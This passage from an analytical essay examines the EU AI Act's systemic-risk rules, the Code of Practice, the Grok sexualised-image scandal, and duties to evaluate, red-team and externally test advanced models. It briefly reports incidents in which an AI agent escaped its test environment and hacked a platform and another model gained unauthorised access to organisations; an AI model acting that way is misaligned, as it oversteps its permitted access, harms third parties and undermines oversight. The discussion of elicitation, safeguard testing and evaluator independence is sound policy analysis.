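Article 1(1), which ETO reproduces in its collection of AI laws, requires a high level of protection of health, safety and the fundamental rights in the Union's Charter, "including democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection". Article 3(65) adds public security and society as a whole. A capable model could damage each of these interests:

- **Public health.** Many medical advice services run on one model, and a fault in it leads them all to recommend a dangerous dose of a common drug.
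- **Safety.** A company lets a model operate the software of a chemical plant, and the model switches off an alarm that it has misread as a fault.
- **Public security.** Attackers use a model to find and exploit an unknown flaw in the control systems of a power grid.
- **Fundamental rights.** Recruitment tools built on the same model all give lower marks to applicants who write in a minority dialect.
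- **Society as a whole.** Most investment firms rely on the same model, which advises them all to sell at the same moment.
- **Democracy.** A foreign government uses a model to run thousands of invented people who each hold long, persuasive conversations with voters.
- **The rule of law.** Officials refuse benefits on a model's advice and cannot give reasons that a court could check.
- **The environment.** Developers train and run ever larger models in data centres that draw heavily on local electricity and water.

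Article 3(65) does not name democracy, the rule of law or the environment, but it can still cover them through the Charter rights or as part of "society as a whole". Recital 110 lists harm to democratic processes. The case for including the environment is the weakest. The definition requires a risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the model, and a provider could argue that a data centre's water use does not qualify because it comes from the scale of the computation.

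The definition also refers to "public" health, so it requires a significant effect on the health of a population. Harm to one patient who follows a chatbot's bad advice is not enough. Discrimination is harder to measure by its effect on a population. A tool that unfairly rejects 1 per cent of applicants has a small statistical effect, but each rejected person has a full claim to equal treatment.

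### The internal market and innovation

The Act's purposes under Article 1(1) also include improving the internal market, promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI and supporting innovation. Recital 1 adds that member states may not restrict the development, marketing or use of AI systems unless the Act expressly authorises them to. A company can therefore sell the same product in 27 countries, but a country that finds the common rules too weak has little room to go further.

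The amendments of July 2026 show how innovation and protection conflict. When the negotiators reached agreement, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) presented the package as part of an agenda for European competitiveness. The delay to the high-risk requirements is meant to let technical standards be finished first. The delay benefits firms that sell recruitment software, but applicants whom the software treats unfairly must wait longer for safeguards. In the European Parliament's press release *AI Act*, Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators, said the aim was legal certainty, with stronger protections "where possible".

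The aims sometimes support each other. A company that skips safety tests can release its model earlier than a careful rival, and a rule that binds both removes this advantage. Recital 6 also mentions the need to build trust, without which hospitals and public offices might not buy AI products. When the aims conflict, the usual legal answer is proportionality. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) defined this as requiring each measure to be suitable, necessary and not excessively burdensome for its purpose. This gives the AI Office an orderly way to reason, but it does not determine how many months of delay a given reduction in risk is worth.

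### The argument for public supervision

Society could leave safety to competition and to lawsuits. The argument that a public authority should supervise providers in advance runs as follows:

1. Much of the harm from an advanced model falls on people who are neither its provider nor its customers.
2. A provider therefore spends less on preventing that harm than would be best for society.
3. The provider alone has most of the information about the danger, so outsiders cannot protect themselves or put pressure on it.
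4. Lawsuits come too late, after the harm has occurred.
5. A public authority can bring about better precautions than the provider would otherwise take, at a reasonable cost.

The classic comparison of liability and regulation is *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), by the American economist Steven Shavell. He identified four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the whole harm, whether victims are likely to sue, and what each instrument costs to administer. In his analysis, knowledge and administrative cost generally favour liability, while inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit favour regulation.

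Customers also suffer from ordinary faults in models, such as invented facts, and their complaints make products safer for everyone. Those complaints don't protect outsiders when the customer wants the harmful result, or when the victim has no dealings with the provider. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked the platform Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three organisations, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a report by Euronews. Neither Hugging Face nor the three organisations could have protected themselves by choosing a different supplier.

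It is an empirical question whether providers spend too little on prevention. They have some reason to invest in it, since a disaster could ruin a company's reputation, and some developers warn about their own products more loudly than any regulator. Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, suspects that such warnings may be partly marketing. She also sees a clear danger that companies under competitive pressure will sell products they have not tested enough, as cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports. The case of xAI supports her concern. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites press reports that the company's safety team for its chatbot Grok had two or three people for most of 2025. An outside estimate put Grok's monthly users at 83.5 million by the end of that year. One company does not prove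 a general rule, but this case shows that a signatory of the Code's safety chapter can economise heavily on safety.

Shavell's paper draws the opposite conclusion from the premise about information. If a company knows its product best, it is also best placed to choose the right precaution, and an authority that knows less may demand the wrong one. Liability uses the company's knowledge by leaving the choice to the company and making it pay for any resulting harm. With AI, however, an authority can demand the information before it demands a precaution. The AI Office did this after the summer's incidents because it found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed voluntarily insufficient. But the providers themselves do not know everything their models can do. Supervision can help with this only if it leads to new tests, because existing documents do not cover what nobody has investigated.

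The premise about lawsuits is too simple as it stands. A court awards damages after the harm, but a company that expects to pay them will take care beforehand. The real weakness lies in what the company can expect to pay. Suppose that a safeguard costs €200 million and reduces the probability of a €100 billion catastrophe from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Its value to society is

0.005 × €100 billion = €500 million,

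so the company ought to buy it. But if the company has assets of only €20 billion, it cannot lose more than that, and the safeguard is worth 0.005 × €20 billion = €100 million to its owners. They will not spend €200 million on it. If the victims have only an even chance of proving which model was involved, the value to the owners falls to €50 million.

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strengthening liability by having courts award punitive damages in smaller cases that could easily have become disasters. A company would then pay in advance for a catastrophe it could never afford. This would improve its incentives only if smaller accidents of the same kind happen first and end up in court. A model that helps someone make a pathogen might cause no small accident beforehand. European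 liability law also has gaps. The Union's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, but under its recitals, discrimination or a breach of privacy does not by itself give rise to liability.

The remaining claim is that an authority can do better. Shavell points out that regulation costs money even when nothing goes wrong, whereas courts are needed only after an accident. This matters less for advanced models, because the Commission has to supervise only a few companies rather than millions of drivers. Political pressure and delay are more serious objections. Cook and Chan (2026) report in *EU vows to defend its stand against X* that after the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, X challenged the fine in court and the US Justice Department applied to support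 the company. An authority that hesitates for fear of such conflicts may achieve less than a private lawsuit would.

Shavell concluded that society should often use regulation and liability together, with regulation setting a minimum and liability encouraging companies to do more. The case for adding supervision is strongest for harm that is vast, widely spread or hard to trace to its source, and weaker for faults that customers notice and can sue over.

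### The ranking of fundamental rights in the Code

Articles 1 and 3(65) give fundamental rights the same status as safety and security. The Code of Practice, however, does not include risks to fundamental rights among the four risks that every signatory must assess. The dispute over this omission began with the third draft, of March 2025, which made assessing these risks optional.

Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues (2025) protested in *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* that this "was never the intention" of the negotiators. The signatories had negotiated the Act themselves. They were Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's work on it, six other current and former members of the Parliament, and the former Spanish minister Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. In their reading, advanced capabilities determine which models belong in the upper tier, and the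 provider of any such model must then assess every risk it poses to the named interests. They accused the drafters of confusing these two steps.

The negotiators' testimony carries weight, but the wording they agreed to is less clear than they claim. Their letter quotes the part of Article 3(65) that lists the protected interests but does not address the opening words, which require the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. A court would start from the text and give less weight to what negotiators wrote about it a year later.

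*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights organisation CDT, argues that the drafters' position fails even on their own reading. It cites research finding that larger models understood African-American English better but were more prejudiced against its speakers. If that holds generally, some discrimination increases with capability and meets the requirement of specificity.

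The drafters gave two reasons for their choice. The first was that other laws deal with these risks better, including the Act's own rules on AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR, the Union's privacy law) and the Digital Services Act. *EU's general purpose AI code*, a commentary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, reports the second reason, which was that developers cannot foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, so downstream providers should answer for applications that infringe rights. This makes sense for a recruitment tool, because its maker knows which jobs it serves and can compare the scores of men and women, while the model's developer may not know the tool exists.

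CDT replied that the other laws leave large gaps. The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines, and most model providers run neither. A product built on an upper-tier model may fall outside the high-risk category, and then nobody has to assess its effects on rights. Even diligent downstream providers can do little about bias in the model itself, and the draft required developers to give them only minimal information about the training data. The delay to the high-risk rules has since widened these gaps.

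Child protection groups objected in *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025) that the draft had also made it voluntary to address child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Both kinds of material are easier to describe than discrimination in general, and sexual images of children are illegal throughout the Union.

The final Code is a compromise. It keeps the four compulsory risks, but signatories must also consider five types of risk that match the interests in Article 3(65), including fundamental rights, and decide which risks of each type are systemic for their model. Its appendix includes child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images among the examples. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice* reports that Benifei was fairly satisfied and said he and others had secured important provisions on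 fundamental rights. In *The EU GPAI Code of Practice*, the human rights organisation WITNESS also called the result a significant step, but criticised the private meetings with industry during the drafting.

A signatory that ignores biological weapons has plainly broken its commitment under the Code. But if it considers discrimination and concludes that the risk is not systemic, it has followed the procedure, and the Code requires no further assessment or safeguards for that risk. To dispute the conclusion, the AI Office has to prove that the signatory judged wrongly, which is harder than proving that it left out a required assessment.

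### Grok's sexualised images

The ranking had its first large test six months after the final Code appeared. On 31 December 2025, Elon Musk shared a picture of himself in a bikini that Grok had generated. Users of X, the social network that xAI had bought earlier that year, then asked the chatbot to undress real women and children in photographs. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites figures from the New York Times and the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle cites the same group's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. On 8 January, X began to restrict the feature by limiting it to paying subscribers. Under pressure from European regulators, it later announced that the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people in revealing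 clothes.

The pictures undermined the dignity and privacy of the people shown, the protection of children and, since most victims were women, equality. People could be victims without being customers of X or xAI. The Digital Services Act was the law most clearly designed to protect them. It requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks of illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to minors or to mental well-being. The European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) announced a formal investigation on 26 January. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced these risks for Grok and whether it submitted a special risk report before adding the chatbot to its service, according to Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026). An official said X had lacked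 effective measures to reduce the risk, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images* reports.

X could reply that the platform law covers what users post, not what a chatbot generates. Yaşar (2026), in *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, considers this the central legal question. The assessment must cover a platform's "related systems", a term the law does not define. She thinks Grok probably qualifies, because users can open it inside X, summon it in a public post and publish its pictures directly. Vergnolle reaches the same conclusion more firmly. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". As of early December 2026, more than ten months after opening its investigation, the Commission had not announced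 a decision.

The platform law does not cover the separate Grok app and website unless the Commission also designates them as a very large service. A picture generated there and sent privately to a victim's classmates would cause the same harm without passing through X.

Chapter V of the AI Act covers the model wherever people use it, but it gave the victims little protection in January 2026. The Commission could not yet fine model providers, and xAI still had time to comply if the model was old enough for the transition period. If Grok passed the requests on to a separate image generator, Article 55 would have applied to that generator only if it qualified as a model with systemic risk itself.

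If the model was in the upper tier and every duty applied, the pictures would meet most of the definition of systemic risk. They had a serious effect on fundamental rights, they were foreseeable, and they spread to millions of people through a product built on the model. The European Commission's text of recital 110 lists the dissemination of illegal content as an example of such a risk. It is again difficult to show that the risk is specific to the most advanced models. Apps that undress people in photographs have existed since about 2017, well before those models, and much smaller models can do the same. The difference this time was that a very popular service let everyone do it in public with almost no effort.

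This was probably not a systemic risk in the Act's sense under the drafters' reading, because it resulted from distribution and missing safeguards rather than high-impact capabilities, but it clearly was one under the negotiators' reading. The drafters' narrower reading fits the definition better. However, it has the odd result that an event on this scale can be a systemic risk under one Union law and not under another that uses the same term.

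Under Recital 118 of the AI Act, the provider of a model built into a very large platform is presumed to have met its duties on systemic risk, because the platform law already requires an assessment. The presumption lapses only if significant risks emerge that the platform law does not cover. It is meant to spare companies from assessing the same danger twice. X's reports did not assess Grok at all, so the presumption could apply even if no assessment was made under either law.

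The legislators responded with a ban that took effect on 2 December 2026. Article 5 of the Act now prohibits AI systems that generate realistic images of an identifiable person's "intimate parts", or of that person in "sexually explicit activities", without explicit consent (quoted in Jarovsky, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, 2026). A separate point bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover. The ban applies to a system whatever its size or capabilities, so it does not require proof of systemic risk. According to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), it covers general services that lack sufficient protection against such use, as well as apps made for the purpose.

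The ban may still not cover all the images that caused outrage in January. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, which relays Politico, reports that they included fake pictures of the Swedish deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini. A bikini picture can humiliate its subject without showing intimate parts or a sexual act. The Commission is accepting comments on draft guidelines until January 2027 and could use them to clarify whether the ban covers such pictures, although guidelines cannot extend the wording of the law.

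Enforcement has begun slowly. On the first day of the ban, nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the Union were still accessible, and Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not appointed authorities to enforce the Act. The same day, the Commission used the platform law to ask Google, Apple and Meta how they keep such apps off their services (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*, 2026). This may be more effective than pursuing each website, many of which operate from outside the Union. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition when it had not yet enforced its existing rules. Her objection is fair in the case of X, but the platform law could not have reached an undressing website with a few thousand users.

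### Who decides how much risk society accepts

With the ban, the legislators decided that society should accept no amount of one harm, but they left that decision open for most other harms from advanced models. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* requires providers to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks but sets no level at which a risk becomes acceptable. Under the Code, each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office judges whether they are adequate.

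Palumbo (2026), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, argues that this arrangement may exceed what the Union's constitutional law allows. He relies partly on the Meroni doctrine, from a 1958 Court of Justice judgment, under which an institution may delegate clearly defined executive powers but not a wide discretion to make policy. He also relies on the case law on Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the legislature authorise the Commission to fill in details of a law but reserves the essential elements for the legislature. In his view, terms as vague as "systemic risk" let companies and the Commission make decisions about contested public values that elected legislators should make. Benifei and his colleagues used the same principle against the Code, which they said was rewriting a legal text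 that the legislators had agreed on.

The strength of the argument depends on whether setting an acceptable level of risk is a technical or a political task. Part of it is technical, since specialists can estimate how much a model helps someone who wants to grow a dangerous virus, and the legislature has no reason to vote on their method. But no test can determine whether a stricter filter is worthwhile if it would prevent one attack in a thousand years and block a tenth of the questions that vaccine researchers ask. That judgment requires weighing security against health, and present losses against an uncertain future benefit. A company that makes this choice decides for people who have not elected it and may never use its products.

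Defenders of the arrangement can answer that Article 55 gives companies a duty but no public power. A car manufacturer does not govern anyone by testing its own brakes, and the Commission can reject a company's conclusions, subject to review by the courts. This answers the objection as it applies to companies, provided that the Commission does check their conclusions. But the Commission must then make the political choice of when a company's criteria are too lax, and the law sets no level of acceptable risk to guide it. Its officials will inevitably take some account of trade relations and competitiveness.

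Fixed limits in the Act would have been more democratic, but legislators would have had to choose them in 2024 for models that nobody had yet built. Legislators can also step in later, as they did with a ban after the Grok images. Kim van Sparrentak and Sergey Lagodinsky, two negotiators who had protested against the Code, promoted the ban. Lagodinsky said the Commission had lacked sufficient tools and "perhaps also sufficient determination". The ban took effect eleven months after the images appeared. Such a delay is acceptable when legislators can learn from a harm and still stop it from recurring, but not when the harm is a pandemic. For such risks, the decisions of companies and the AI Office may be the only ones made in time.

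## The duty to evaluate models and to assess and reduce their risks

Article 55 prescribes the work a provider must do before deciding what level of risk is acceptable, but does not set that level. Article 55(1)(a) requires the provider to evaluate the model using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model cause harm. Article 55(1)(b) requires the provider to assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether the risks arise from the model's development, sale or use.

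### State-of-the-art testing, and risks during development

The Act does not define "state of the art". For signatories, the safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines it as the forefront of research, governance and technology. That is a higher standard than "best practice", which means the methods that providers accept as best. A signatory therefore cannot defend an outdated test by pointing out that its competitors use it too. It may use a simpler method only if that method conclusively rules out the risk. For example, if a model cannot answer basic questions about viruses, the signatory does not need a laboratory study to show that the model would be of little help to bioterrorists.

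Point (a) requires evaluation protocols that are both standardised and state of the art. These requirements are hard to meet together because a protocol usually becomes standard only after wide use, and by then researchers may have found its faults. The Code gives priority to the newest methods.

Under the European Commission's *Recital 114*, providers should evaluate a model, especially before they first place it on the market, and keep assessing its risks for as long as it exists. The law firm Freshfields notes that, in the Commission's view, this period starts with the main training run.

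The law covers development because a model can do damage before it has customers. A thief can copy it, or it can break out of a test environment, as an OpenAI agent did in the summer of 2026. Recital 115 accordingly refers to serious incidents that result from "the development or use" of a model. However, Article 3(63) excludes models in research and development before they reach the market. The two provisions are compatible if a company that intends to sell a model must consider the risks from the start of training, while a company that never places its model on the market has no duties under Article 55. On that reading, a developer could avoid the duty by keeping its most dangerous model in-house, provided that internal use does not count as placing it on the market.

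### Identifying risks and building scenarios

Signatories of the Code carry out a full risk assessment at least once before they place a model on the market. They repeat it if they have reason to think their grounds for accepting the risks no longer hold. Between full assessments, they run lighter tests, often automated, at trigger points they chose in advance. A trigger point might be a certain amount of training computation or the day the model is given internet access.

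The assessment begins with a list of risks, which always includes the four named ones. The signatory looks for others by reviewing the interests that Article 3(65) protects and the possible sources of harm. The European Commission's text of the Code lists 14 capabilities, such as planning over long periods, and 10 propensities, or behavioural tendencies, such as inventing facts. It also lists 13 circumstances that affect risk, including the tools a model can use and the number of its users.

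For each risk, the signatory then writes scenarios describing how the harm could occur. Suppose a company has trained a model with a good knowledge of virology. In one scenario, a person without laboratory training uses the model as a tutor to try to grow a known virus. In another, an experienced virologist wants to make a virus more contagious. The company has to test for these separately, because the beginner needs help with routine laboratory work that the virologist has already mastered.

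Next, the company gathers information that does not depend on its own model. The Code suggests literature reviews, expert interviews, records of past incidents and studies of other models on the market. For the beginner's scenario, the company would want to know where untrained people usually fail and how much they can already learn from textbooks and websites. The Code describes the biological risk partly as "significantly lowering the barriers to entry", so the risk depends on how much the model adds to the help already available.

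### Drawing out a model's full capability

A model may fail a test because it lacks an ability, or because the testers did not use it well. Elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's abilities, can involve better instructions, more time to work on an answer, access to software tools, or further training. Testers can also use a "helpful-only" version of the model, which its developer has not trained to refuse dangerous requests.

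Allowing several attempts has a large effect. If a model solves a task in 20 per cent of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of solving it at least once in five attempts is

1 − 0.8^5 ≈ 0.67.

A company that reported only single attempts would show a success rate of 20 per cent, but a user who made five attempts and could recognise a correct answer would succeed two times out of three. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares the Code's rule with the practice of eight developers, records five-attempt results of this kind in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

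Under the Code, signatories must test a model with at least as much skill as the people who might misuse it in the scenario being assessed. Matching a beginner could mean trying the tricks for evading safeguards that circulate on public forums, while matching a well-funded group could mean training the model further on specialist data. Signatories must also test the model with the tools it is likely to have in actual use.

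The Code also sets standards for the quality of the tests. Their results must be accurate under the test conditions, indicate something about how the model behaves outside them, and be reproducible by others. The testers need expertise in both evaluation and the relevant danger. They also need enough time, and the Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods. Signatories must also explore the model in an open-ended way, because fixed tests will not reveal abilities that nobody thought to test for.

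The company in the example might begin with written questions about laboratory problems. If the model answers them as well as trained virologists, the company needs a more demanding test, because good written advice may be useless to someone who lacks the laboratory skills to follow it. The Code mentions "human uplift studies", which measure how much a model improves people's performance. The company could recruit 200 beginners and ask them to grow a harmless virus that requires similar techniques. Half would use the model with its safeguards removed, and the other half would use only the internet. If 35 people in the first group and 20 in the second succeeded, the model would have raised the success rate by 15 percentage points.

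### Estimating the risk

The study covers only one part of an attack. Signatories must also model how the harm would unfold and estimate its probability and severity. Suppose that experts put a beginner's chance of obtaining the dangerous virus at 10 per cent and the chance of releasing it effectively at 5 per cent. These figures, like those of the study, are invented for the purpose of illustration. If the model helps only with growing the virus, the chance that a whole attempt succeeds is

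without the model: 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.0010,
with the model: 0.10 × 0.35 × 0.05 = 0.00175.

Ten serious attempts a year would lead to a successful attack about once in 100 years without the model and once in 57 years with it. If an attack killed 10,000 people on average, the model would add 75 expected deaths a year. One wrong assumption could throw this estimate off. For example, if the model also doubled the chance of an effective release, the probability of a successful attempt would double to 0.0035, and no laboratory could safely test the release step.

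The Code does not require such calculations. A signatory may express its estimate as a score such as "moderate", or as a combination of "unlikely" and "high impact". That is reasonable for a risk such as loss of control, for which there is little data. But the AI Office would find it harder to spot a mistake in such an estimate than in the calculation above, where it could question each factor.

### Tiers, safety margins and the decision to release

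Signatories decide whether a risk is acceptable by comparing the evidence with risk tiers they defined beforehand. The tiers must be measurable and based on the model's capabilities, though signatories can add other measures. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Signatories must use tiers for the four named risks, but for other risks, such as discrimination, they can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

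METR (2025), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, offers companies a template for these rules. An earlier version from METR proposes an unacceptable tier for cyber offence that a model reaches when it can carry out attacks of a specified sophistication autonomously. METR points out that the Code does not prescribe this wording. For the biological scenario, a company could define three tiers:

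| Tier | The model's effect on beginners | Safeguards before release |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raises their success rate by less than 5 percentage points | Ordinary monitoring |
| 2 | Raises it by 5 to 20 points | Refusal training and filters for dangerous requests |
| 3 | Raises it by more than 20 points | Dangerous biology only for vetted researchers, and strong protection against theft |

The measured increase of 15 points falls within tier 2. But with only 100 people in each group, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 27 points, so the true effect could well be in tier 3. The Code requires a safety margin to allow for such uncertainty. The margin must also account for tests that failed to bring out the model's full ability, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that might fail. A cautious company would therefore apply tier 3 safeguards. With 1,000 people in each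 group and the same success rates, the interval would narrow to 11 to 19 points and tier 2 would be easier to defend, so the margin gives companies a reason to pay for better studies.

AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* praises the tiers because companies have to decide well before a release which capabilities would be unacceptable. This is an advantage because a company that has already announced a launch date will be tempted to interpret an awkward result generously. But the commitment is limited because each company sets its own tiers. The company in the example could have started tier 3 at 40 points. It can also change its tiers later if it records how and why. The AI Office therefore has to examine where a company has set its tiers and whether it changed them shortly before a release.

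If the risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has reduced the risk to an acceptable level. It can add safeguards, restrict access, postpone the release or withdraw a model already on sale. It must then repeat the assessment with the changes in place. In the example, the company would run the study again with filters switched on and ask specialists to try to get round them. Even if the beginners now do no better than those who use only the internet, the company cannot rely on the filters alone if the specialists get past them within a day, because the Code requires safeguards to be sufficiently robust against deliberate attacks.

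Which safeguards work also depends on how the company releases the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers can block requests and improve its filters. If it publishes the model's parameters, anyone with the necessary skill can train the refusals away, so the company has to assess the model roughly as though it had never been trained to refuse. Removing dangerous material from the training data could still help, although this might make the model less useful to vaccine researchers. The Code encourages methods that reduce the danger while keeping such benefits.

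### Monitoring after release

Once the model is on the market, the signatory has to look for signs that its assessment was wrong. It can collect complaints, pay people who find weaknesses, and search public forums for new ways of misusing the model. If it runs its own products on the model, it must monitor those too. If a trick for defeating the biological filters were widely shared, the company in the example would have to reconsider its decision.

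Signatories must also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the most capable version on sale and to the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning before answering, the researchers must be able to read that too. The company may not take legal action or otherwise retaliate against researchers who follow certain rules, such as not deliberately accessing users' confidential data. It also normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. These rules protect researchers who report embarrassing results, but the company chooses who gets access, using criteria it publishes itself.

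### Forecasting the next tier

For each risk with tiers, a signatory must also estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached. It can give a range of dates or a set of probabilities, but must explain its assumptions. It may draw on surveys or on forecasts made jointly with other providers.

These forecasts are useful because strong safeguards take time to build. Suppose the company in the example has only tier 2 models and estimates a 30 per cent chance of reaching tier 3 within 12 months and a 70 per cent chance within 24 months. It needs a year to improve its protection against theft. Even if it starts at once, there is a 30 per cent chance that a tier 3 model will be ready first. The company would then have to delay the model or accept a risk that its own rules forbid. The AI Office can also compare the forecasts of several companies and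 prepare for a danger that most of them expect soon.

A company has reasons to forecast that its models will reach a risk tier late, since an early date reveals its plans and invites questions. The Code treats forecasts as estimates that may change and sets no penalty for mistaken ones, but the AI Office can compare them with what happened. If a company's models repeatedly reach a tier a year earlier than it forecast, the Office could ask for a wider safety margin, because the margin must reflect the historical accuracy of similar assessments.

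### External evaluators

A company that tests its own model has an interest in the result. The Code therefore requires signatories to have independent external evaluators test it as well. An evaluator is independent if it has no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The evaluator must also know the subject, have experience in testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect trade secrets.

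The definition leaves open whether a fee makes an evaluator dependent. A university group that earns a small part of its income from one developer is probably independent, but a new firm with a single large customer probably is not, even if its staff are honest, because it could not afford to lose the contract.

The requirement has two exceptions. Under one, a signatory can do without external evaluators if it looked for them early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint any with adequate qualifications. It must then account for the additional uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is necessary while there are few specialists in fields such as the misuse of virology. However, a company could cause the shortage itself by offering evaluators low pay and difficult conditions.

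The other exception is for a model at least as safe as a "safe reference model". The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the company must know of nothing else that would materially increase the risk. This spares companies from commissioning a full set of outside tests for every small, cheap version of a model they have already assessed. A model that was on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 can also serve as a reference model without having gone through the Code's assessment, if the company knows it well enough and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

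Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares the Code's rule on external testing with the practice of eight developers. Some of them, such as Meta and Alibaba Cloud, have not signed the safety chapter. They could argue that the Act does not require external testing, since recital 114 refers to "internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. The Code is stricter than the Act on this point, and a provider that has not signed it could try to satisfy the AI Office with good internal tests.

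Developers often give external evaluators little access, information and time, which makes the evaluators' findings less reliable, according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They object that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what this means in practice. This criticism is partly fair. The Code names several kinds of access, including to a model's internal calculations and to a version without refusals, and gives 20 business days as a guide. But it requires many of these only "as appropriate", which it defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating the risk. That definition does not settle disagreements between a company and an evaluator about what is necessary.

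The drafters could reply that methods change too quickly for a fixed list. In a statement on the website EU AI Act, the chairs of the safety chapter acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but considered the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world. Detailed rules on access would be easier to enforce, and the AI Office could add them in guidance without amending the Code.

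The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026), published on 12 June, invited experts to an online workshop planned for 15 July on the independence and qualifications of external evaluators. The AI Office looked for people who had tested advanced models or published influential work on the subject, and wanted their opinions to develop "robust requirements". Clear requirements would help companies choose evaluators and make it harder for them to appoint a friendly but unqualified one.

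### Evaluators inside the laboratories

An ordinary external evaluator usually sees a nearly finished model for a few weeks. It cannot observe how the developer's staff use unreleased models, or find out which worrying results the developer saw months earlier. Embedded evaluation is meant to solve this problem. The AI Office describes it in the European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026 as giving qualified independent evaluators "employee-like access" to a provider's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

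In his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed embedded third-party evaluators and committed his company to admitting them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Both pledges are voluntary, and the companies could still decide how much the evaluators see and whether they may publish their findings.

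The AI Office plans to discuss such questions at an online workshop in January 2027. It asks whether evaluators should see training data, records of internal use and incident reports, and whether companies should warn them before adopting new training methods. It also asks how long evaluators should stay, how to resolve disputes over the scope of their work, and on what grounds a company may delay or black out part of a report. One proposal would have a regulator such as the AI Office grade the evaluators.

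Evaluators who work closely with a company can learn more, but they also find it harder to remain independent. Someone who has worked beside the developers for a year may come to share their assumptions or hope for a job at the company. The AI Office therefore also raises the possibility of rotating evaluators and of cooling-off periods during which they could not go to work for the company. Publication rights are equally important. If an evaluator discovers a serious danger but may tell only the company, the public is no better protected than by an internal test, unless the company acts on the finding or the Office learns of it some other way.

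### What evaluations can and cannot show

The procedure relies on tests to show that a risk is acceptable, but tests are better at showing that it is not. If a model guides beginners through growing a virus, it has that ability. A model that fails the test may still have it, because the testers may have prompted it badly or stopped too early.

Even flawless results leave some doubt. Suppose that a model refuses dangerous requests in all of 10,000 tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of seeing no failure in n tests is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence satisfies

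(1 − p)^n = 0.05, or approximately p = 3/n.

If a model gives no dangerous answers in 10,000 tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.03 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, 300 of every million dangerous requests would succeed. The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real requests, but attackers will look for kinds of request that the testers did not try.

Public benchmarks are a particularly weak basis for the claim that a risk is acceptable. In *Bench-2-CoP*, Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and propensities listed in the Code. They selected five benchmarks that developers commonly use, based on the published documents of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and added Humanity's Last Exam, a newer set of expert questions. A language model then classified each question by the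 capability or propensity it tests, and human experts labelled a sample of 597 questions to check these classifications.

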